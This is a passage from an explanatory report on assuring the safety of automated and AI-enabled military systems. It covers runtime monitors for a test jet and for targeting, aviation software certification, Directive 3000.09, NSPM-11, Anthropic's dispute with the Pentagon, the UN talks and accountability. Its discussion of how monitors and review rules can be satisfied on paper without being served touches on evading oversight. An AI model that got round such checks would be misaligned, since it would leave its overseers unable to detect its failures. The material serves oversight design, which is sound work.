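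In the design by Hobbs and colleagues, the neural network, both monitors and the safety pilot's displays all receive the same position reports, so a wrong report would be a common-cause failure. The design requires both aircraft to check whether the reported values are reasonable. This would catch a position that jumps three kilometres in a tenth of a second, but probably not one that drifts slowly. The safety pilot's eyesight is better protection. The test would be flown only in daylight and clear weather, and the network's training would encourage it to stay level with or below the other aircraft so that the pilot could see it.

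The analysis also found a gap in the procedure for changing the geofence during a flight. An engineer might enter a new boundary so close to the jet that no manoeuvre could keep the jet inside it. The software therefore has to check that the jet can stay inside the new boundary before the monitor receives it, and warn the pilot if the jet can't.

If the monitor fails, it must alert the pilot and send an error signal that automatically switches control to the pilot. The pilot must also know which desirable conditions the monitor does not enforce, such as staying out of the other aircraft's jet wash.

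STPA produces requirements but does not estimate the probability that the aircraft will meet them. Hobbs and colleagues leave the acceptable rates of missed dangers and false alarms for engineers to set during design. The analysis covers a planned test, and its results depend on which scenarios the team thinks of. STPA is still a good way to find faults before they become expensive to fix, especially in a protective layer that can override everything else.

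### Why a target has no altitude floor

A similar monitor for targeting would block an attack on a building that is not a lawful target. It already has a simple backup, which is to hold fire. Holding fire usually only delays a planned strike on a fixed site, but it could be fatal for a ship under missile attack. The difficult part is the safety function, which must determine whether the target is lawful.

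Several instruments can measure an aircraft's height independently, and engineers can check the readings afterwards. No sensor measures whether a building is a lawful target, because that depends on how people use it or intend to use it, and on the military advantage of destroying it at the time. Two identical buildings can differ in status, and a building's status can change overnight. An aircraft also approaches its minimum height gradually, so a monitor can detect the danger in advance, whereas a targeting screen may show no change when a barracks becomes a school.

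A monitor that blocks any strike when a classifier puts the probability of military use below 95% would have the same weakness as the system it supervises. That probability would be another estimate from the same kind of data, with the errors that the Air Force's overconfident missile detector showed.

However, armed forces can set limits on conditions that software can measure and that tend to accompany mistakes. They could hold a target for rechecking if nobody has verified the building's use in the past 180 days, if it lies within 500 metres of a listed school or hospital, or if fewer than two independent sources support its classification. As in Guardrails, the worst result would decide, so failing one check would be enough to hold a target. If these rules held 300 of 1,000 planned targets and each took ten minutes to recheck, ten people could finish in five hours.

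These limits would catch only some errors. Officials reportedly reviewed the Minab building several times without correcting its record, so it might have passed a rule that counted any recent review as verification. A no-strike radius would have worked only if the list of schools came from an independent source, such as public maps, rather than the military's own database. In a dense city, the same radius might also block most lawful targets, and commanders would face pressure to reduce it or grant exceptions.

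People can also follow a measurable rule without serving its purpose. Staff with a deadline could update the date on a record without looking at new images. Software could block any approval made less than ten minutes after an officer opened the file. That would prevent the 20-second reviews that Israeli officers described, but the software could not detect whether the officer spent those ten minutes reading.

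## What regulators and militaries require before control is delegated

A written rule can require a review, and software can enforce a ten-minute wait, but neither ensures that anyone looks properly. One way to judge a rule is to ask whether an organisation that followed it exactly would discover a silent failure. By this test, civil aviation's rules work fairly well for hand-written software but are poorly suited to machine-learned software. American military policy requires many of the right measures, but it exempts some important weapons from its strictest review and doesn't clearly cover decision-support systems.

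### Severity ratings in civil aviation

To certify an airliner, engineers list the ways each function could fail and rate each failure by its effect. The rating determines how rare the failure must be and how rigorously they must develop any software that could cause it.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 1 per billion flight hours | A |
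| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 per 10 million | B |
| Major | Much heavier workload for the crew, possible injuries | 1 per 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly heavier workload | 1 per 1,000 | D |

DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software, sets 71 objectives for level A, the most critical level, and 26 for level D. For example, engineers must trace requirements to the code that implements them. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Engineers don't assign the software itself a failure rate, because testing can't confirm rates as low as those required.

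Certification rules also deal directly with one kind of silent failure. A latent failure is a fault that stays hidden until something else goes wrong, such as a dead backup sensor. European rules, and American ones since 2024, require manufacturers to eliminate significant latent failures where practical and otherwise to limit how long they can last. If a backup fails at a rate λ and mechanics test it every T hours, the average chance that it is already dead when needed is about

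λT / 2

A backup that fails once in 100,000 hours will be broken 0.5% of the time if mechanics test it every 1,000 hours, but 0.005% of the time if they test it every 10 hours.

These rules would expose many wrong inputs, but if engineers rate a failure's severity too low, as Boeing did with MCAS, every later requirement is weaker.

### Learned software

Two of the main checks on ordinary code reveal little about a neural network. The first is tracing each requirement to the code that implements it, but reviewers can't trace a requirement to any one of a million numbers that training has adjusted. The second is measuring how much of the code the tests have run. A program that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds long lists of numbers, so a single ordinary picture can make it execute nearly every line while leaving almost all the situations in which the network might be wrong untested.

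EASA, the European aviation regulator, published guidance on machine learning in a 2024 concept paper. It covers software that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves more independent systems for later. Applicants define the operating conditions, show that the training and test data represent them, and measure how well the model handles data it has not seen. Once the system is in service, they monitor whether its inputs stay within those conditions and record enough data to investigate problems.

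In November 2025 EASA followed this with a formal rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, and took comments until February 2026. The proposal contains general specifications for trustworthy AI, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act. EASA planned a second proposal to apply these specifications to particular areas of aviation.

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a plan, not a set of requirements. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which engineers train and then freeze, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. A frozen network stays the same as the version engineers tested, but one that keeps learning may differ from that version by the next flight. The FAA intends to start with low-risk uses and rely on industry standards where it can.

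The most important of those standards is ARP6983/ED-324, which SAE International and EUROCAE have been drafting together. It is meant to do for machine learning roughly what DO-178C does for ordinary code, starting with models trained before installation. As far as the public record shows, none of these documents yet gives manufacturers an established way to certify a neural network whose failure could be catastrophic.

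The European approach would probably catch some of the failures described earlier. If the Air Force had listed viewing angle among the operating conditions of its missile detector, a monitor could have warned that the overhead pictures were outside them. But someone has to think of listing the angle. The data must also represent the combinations of conditions, and five conditions with ten ranges each already produce 100,000. The approach would not reveal a wrong objective if the test labels contained the same mistake.

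### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. According to Breaking Defense, the Pentagon said the 2023 text doesn't prohibit any particular weapon system.

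Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon stays within the time and area its commander intended, and that it stops or requests further input if it can't. Testers must also assess the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, before it is fielded. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

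One clause addresses silent failure by requiring the officials to verify, before fielding, that a monitoring regime can identify changes in the "operational environment, data inputs, and use" that could contribute to failures. A unit that followed this clause would have a good chance of noticing that a sensor had degraded, or that it was using a desert-trained classifier in a jungle.

The requirement to monitor data inputs applies only to weapons that need the senior review. Weapons supervised by a person are exempt from that review if they strike objects such as missiles and aircraft to defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. That probably describes Patriot and Aegis in their automatic modes. Exempt weapons still require realistic testing, and their owners must watch for changes in design or environment that call for more of it. The exemption makes sense because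 a base under missile attack urgently needs a working defence, but it is harder to justify on safety grounds, since this kind of system shot down the Tornado after the aircraft's IFF had stopped replying.

The directive also requires both quick fixes and careful review, which can conflict when the software is learned. Testers must confirm that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour. They must also test each change to confirm that it hasn't degraded critical safety features, and a substantially different algorithm needs a new senior review. If engineers retrain a network to fix a fault quickly, someone must decide just as quickly whether it is now substantially different, even though every parameter may have changed.

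Outsiders can't check how well the review works. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson, asked which weapons had gone through the review, declined to discuss any particular system.

### The order to revise it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised text, so outsiders can still assess only the 2023 version.

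The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires AI to be reliable, robust and controllable. Its definition of controllability includes the ability to monitor a system's outcomes and take corrective action. For a targeting system, monitoring outcomes has to include finding out who was in a building that was struck. To meet this definition, an armed force would need more of the civilian-harm specialists whom the Pentagon has reportedly cut.

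Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order to warn that a rushed update could weaken testing and lead to friendly fire, and that an enemy might deliberately cause such an incident to turn a host country against American bases. He also asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by decision-support systems' recommendations.

Hegseth's September memo on defences against drones shows what a faster approval process might look like. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using a system. Approvers will issue interim permission when testing indicates low or manageable risk. One service may not repeat another's safety review for the same use of the same system unless a material change creates new risk. Legal reviews should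 take no more than ten days once reviewers have the necessary information.

Counting delay as a risk is sensible, because soldiers die while a useful defence awaits approval. But the risk of fielding an untested system is harder to see. A commander can count last month's drone attacks, but nobody knows how likely a new system is to mistake a friendly helicopter for a drone until somebody tests for it. Reusing another service's review saves time, but any mistake in that review then affects both services.

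### The gap around decision support

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to systems that "are not weapon systems". A platform such as Maven, which ranks targets but does not fire weapons, can therefore fall outside it, even if hundreds of strikes depend on its output. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right, and that the Pentagon should update its definition.

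The current text leaves some room for this reading, because its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapons that use autonomy to find, identify and prioritise targets for an operator. If Maven counted as semi-autonomous because people choose each target, it would still be exempt from the senior review, but it would need realistic testing, clear information about the system's status, and data sources that staff can audit. Auditable data sources might have helped at Minab if an auditor had asked when someone last verified the record.

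A broad definition would probably turn the review into a formality, because intelligence databases, mapping tools and even spreadsheets all influence targeting. A narrower test would be whether the software's output determines which people or buildings a reviewer considers at all.

The gap will matter more if the Pentagon's plans go ahead. Its targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026 without public disclosure, envisages a move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, adds that the doctrine acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously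 select or strike targets. The official was describing current practice, so the reply is compatible with the doctrine's description of a possible future. People supervising such systems would face the monitoring problems seen in the laboratory experiments.

In June, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer reported that US Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force (*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). In September, a group of Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials that weak governance of AI may already have led to faulty operations (Briseño, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*, 2026). Formal human authority would not have been enough at Minab, where people held it at every stage.

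### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to set limits. Anthropic, which makes Claude, would not let the US military use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon rejected those limits on 27 February 2026. Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that the necessary safeguards don't yet exist. It did not object to partly autonomous weapons and accepted that fully autonomous ones might eventually be needed for defence.

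Pentagon officials said they had no plans for either use. But they wanted access to the models for all lawful purposes, and argued that a private company should not dictate how the armed forces make operational decisions. Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court.

Both sides had reasonable arguments. Nobody elected Anthropic, it knows little about classified operations, and a commander can't safely depend on software that a supplier might restrict in the middle of a war. However, a use can be lawful even if the software isn't good enough for it, and the supplier probably knows more than anyone about where its model fails. A contractual ban keeps the software out of one role but doesn't detect errors, and Claude could still contribute to mistakes in decision support, a use Anthropic allowed.

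NSPM-11 requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that many people consider this a response to the dispute. The memorandum also requires that no company be able to disable or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. The second rule helps safety because testers need to know that the version in service is the one they tested. The Pentagon could also require suppliers to disclose every condition in which they know their model is unreliable.

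### Who does the testing

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs an office that checks weapons independently of the programmes that build them. Under Directive 3000.09, the office sets standards for realistic tests and for collecting data after a weapon enters service. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it cut from 94 people to 46, saying it duplicated other work and did things the law didn't require. The services have their own testers, so the cut doesn't halve the amount of testing, but it leaves fewer people whose careers don't depend on a programme's success.

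In December 2025 the GAO, Congress's auditor, made 13 recommendations for better weapons testing, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). For an October 2026 review of military AI, it surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including software that automatically identifies targets. Officials from three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and officials from four said their system's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that the division that helps teach those principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

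Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But monitoring after deployment is the requirement most likely to expose a silent failure. Designers have to plan for it because they decide what data the system records.

The Pentagon is also reorganising its work on autonomy and aims to create a command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, one joint task force is expected to handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own operational test authority. Testers who work closely with users may find practical problems sooner. But if the organisation that wants a weapon fielded also judges whether it is ready, its testers could face the same pressure as the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf.

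### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The chair's working text centred on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The measures under discussion included limits on the types of target and on how long, where and on what scale a weapon operates.

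The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Instead, the experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) also reports that the Red Cross regretted that states had missed an opportunity. The Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest.

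About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed negotiations, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Existing humanitarian law covers these weapons, as opponents of a treaty have generally argued, but it contains no specific requirements for testing or human control. Ukraine, which is at war and has an obvious interest in such weapons, was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

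The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block a decision. Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled during the week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials now suggest preparing for a process outside the convention. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this in the 1990s and quickly got a strong treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

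Even a binding treaty might do little about undetected failures. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell from the outside whether a launcher's software will wait for a person's approval before firing. The talks also leave out decision-support systems like Lavender and Maven. A ban on unpredictable weapons could still help, because a government would have to test a weapon thoroughly to show that it was predictable.

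### Who takes the blame

Most of these rules make a person responsible for what the software does. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that this can be unfair and hide the real fault. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator of an automated system may absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. In one of her examples, Air France 447, the public focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation, which had left them out of practice and then returned control to them in a confusing emergency.

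The Army board that recommended reprimanding the Patriot tactical director arguably did the same. The arrangement is bad for safety as well as for the operator, because if an inquiry finds an officer careless, the military can replace the officer and leave the software, training and staffing unchanged.

The usual reply is that people take more care when they expect to answer for the result, and that without a responsible person, nobody has much reason to insist on another check. The experiment on airline pilots weakly supports this. Elish's argument can also be taken too far. Investigators had good reason to hold the Gettysburg's captain responsible, as they did, despite his faulty equipment.

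Holding people responsible is most likely to make them more careful when they have the power to act. An officer who has 20 seconds and one screen can't check more thoroughly, even under threat of punishment. The commander who set the 20-second limit could improve the check, and so could the official who decided that nobody needed to verify old records. NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use "at every level of command", which could include both. For this to work, somebody has to write down before an operation who is responsible for the data, the software's limits, the pace of work and the final decision.

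### Requirements that an inspector could check

"Appropriate human judgment" is too vague for an inspector to test, but the rules and the failures suggest more specific requirements, each with a practical check.

| Requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|
| An independent data source | Remove one source from the file and see whether anything else supports the decision |
| Time to review | Compare the number of cases with the reviewers and minutes available |
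| Authority to stop | Order an unannounced halt in an exercise and time it |
| Logging | Reconstruct a past decision from the log alone |
| Incident reporting | Follow a near miss from the operator's report to the correction |
| Conditions for withdrawing authority | Find the written threshold and the person who must act on it |

The first check has to trace the information to its original source. A target file may cite a map, a database and an intelligence summary that all copied the same entry from ten years ago. Reviewers who saw only the three citations would not know that the file depended entirely on that entry.

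Twelve reviewers who need 15 minutes per case can handle 48 cases an hour. If the software sends 200 an hour, either 152 must wait or the reviewers must spend less than four minutes on each. The rule should specify which happens, and for planned strikes on fixed sites the extra cases should wait. Waiting doesn't work for missile defence, where the time available may be shorter than any useful review, so people have to do the checking beforehand by limiting where and when the automatic mode can operate.

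A stop order is useful only if it arrives in time. If the Gettysburg's carrier group had timed one in an exercise, it might have learned that its watch officer had the authority to stop an engagement but could not use it in practice.

Logs and incident reports should cover near misses as well as accidents. Airlines have flight recorders and confidential reporting schemes, which let investigators find a fault before it kills anyone. Armed forces would have to keep much of this information secret, but an inspector with clearance could still read it. Crews who report honestly also need protection from punishment, or they will stop reporting.

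The last requirement is a rule for withdrawing the software's authority. Organisations perhaps leave this out more often than any other requirement, even when they have decided how good software must be to receive authority. Suppose a command accepts a 2% error rate and checks 200 of the software's decisions each month against independent evidence, expecting about four errors. If it suspends the software whenever it finds ten or more, a true error rate of 2% will trigger a suspension in less than 1% of months. If the true rate has risen to 8%, the chance of suspension is about 96% each month. Commanders should set the threshold before a campaign starts, because during one they will be under pressure to explain errors away. They should also suspend the software if the monthly checks stop, since a month without checks would otherwise look the same as a month without errors.
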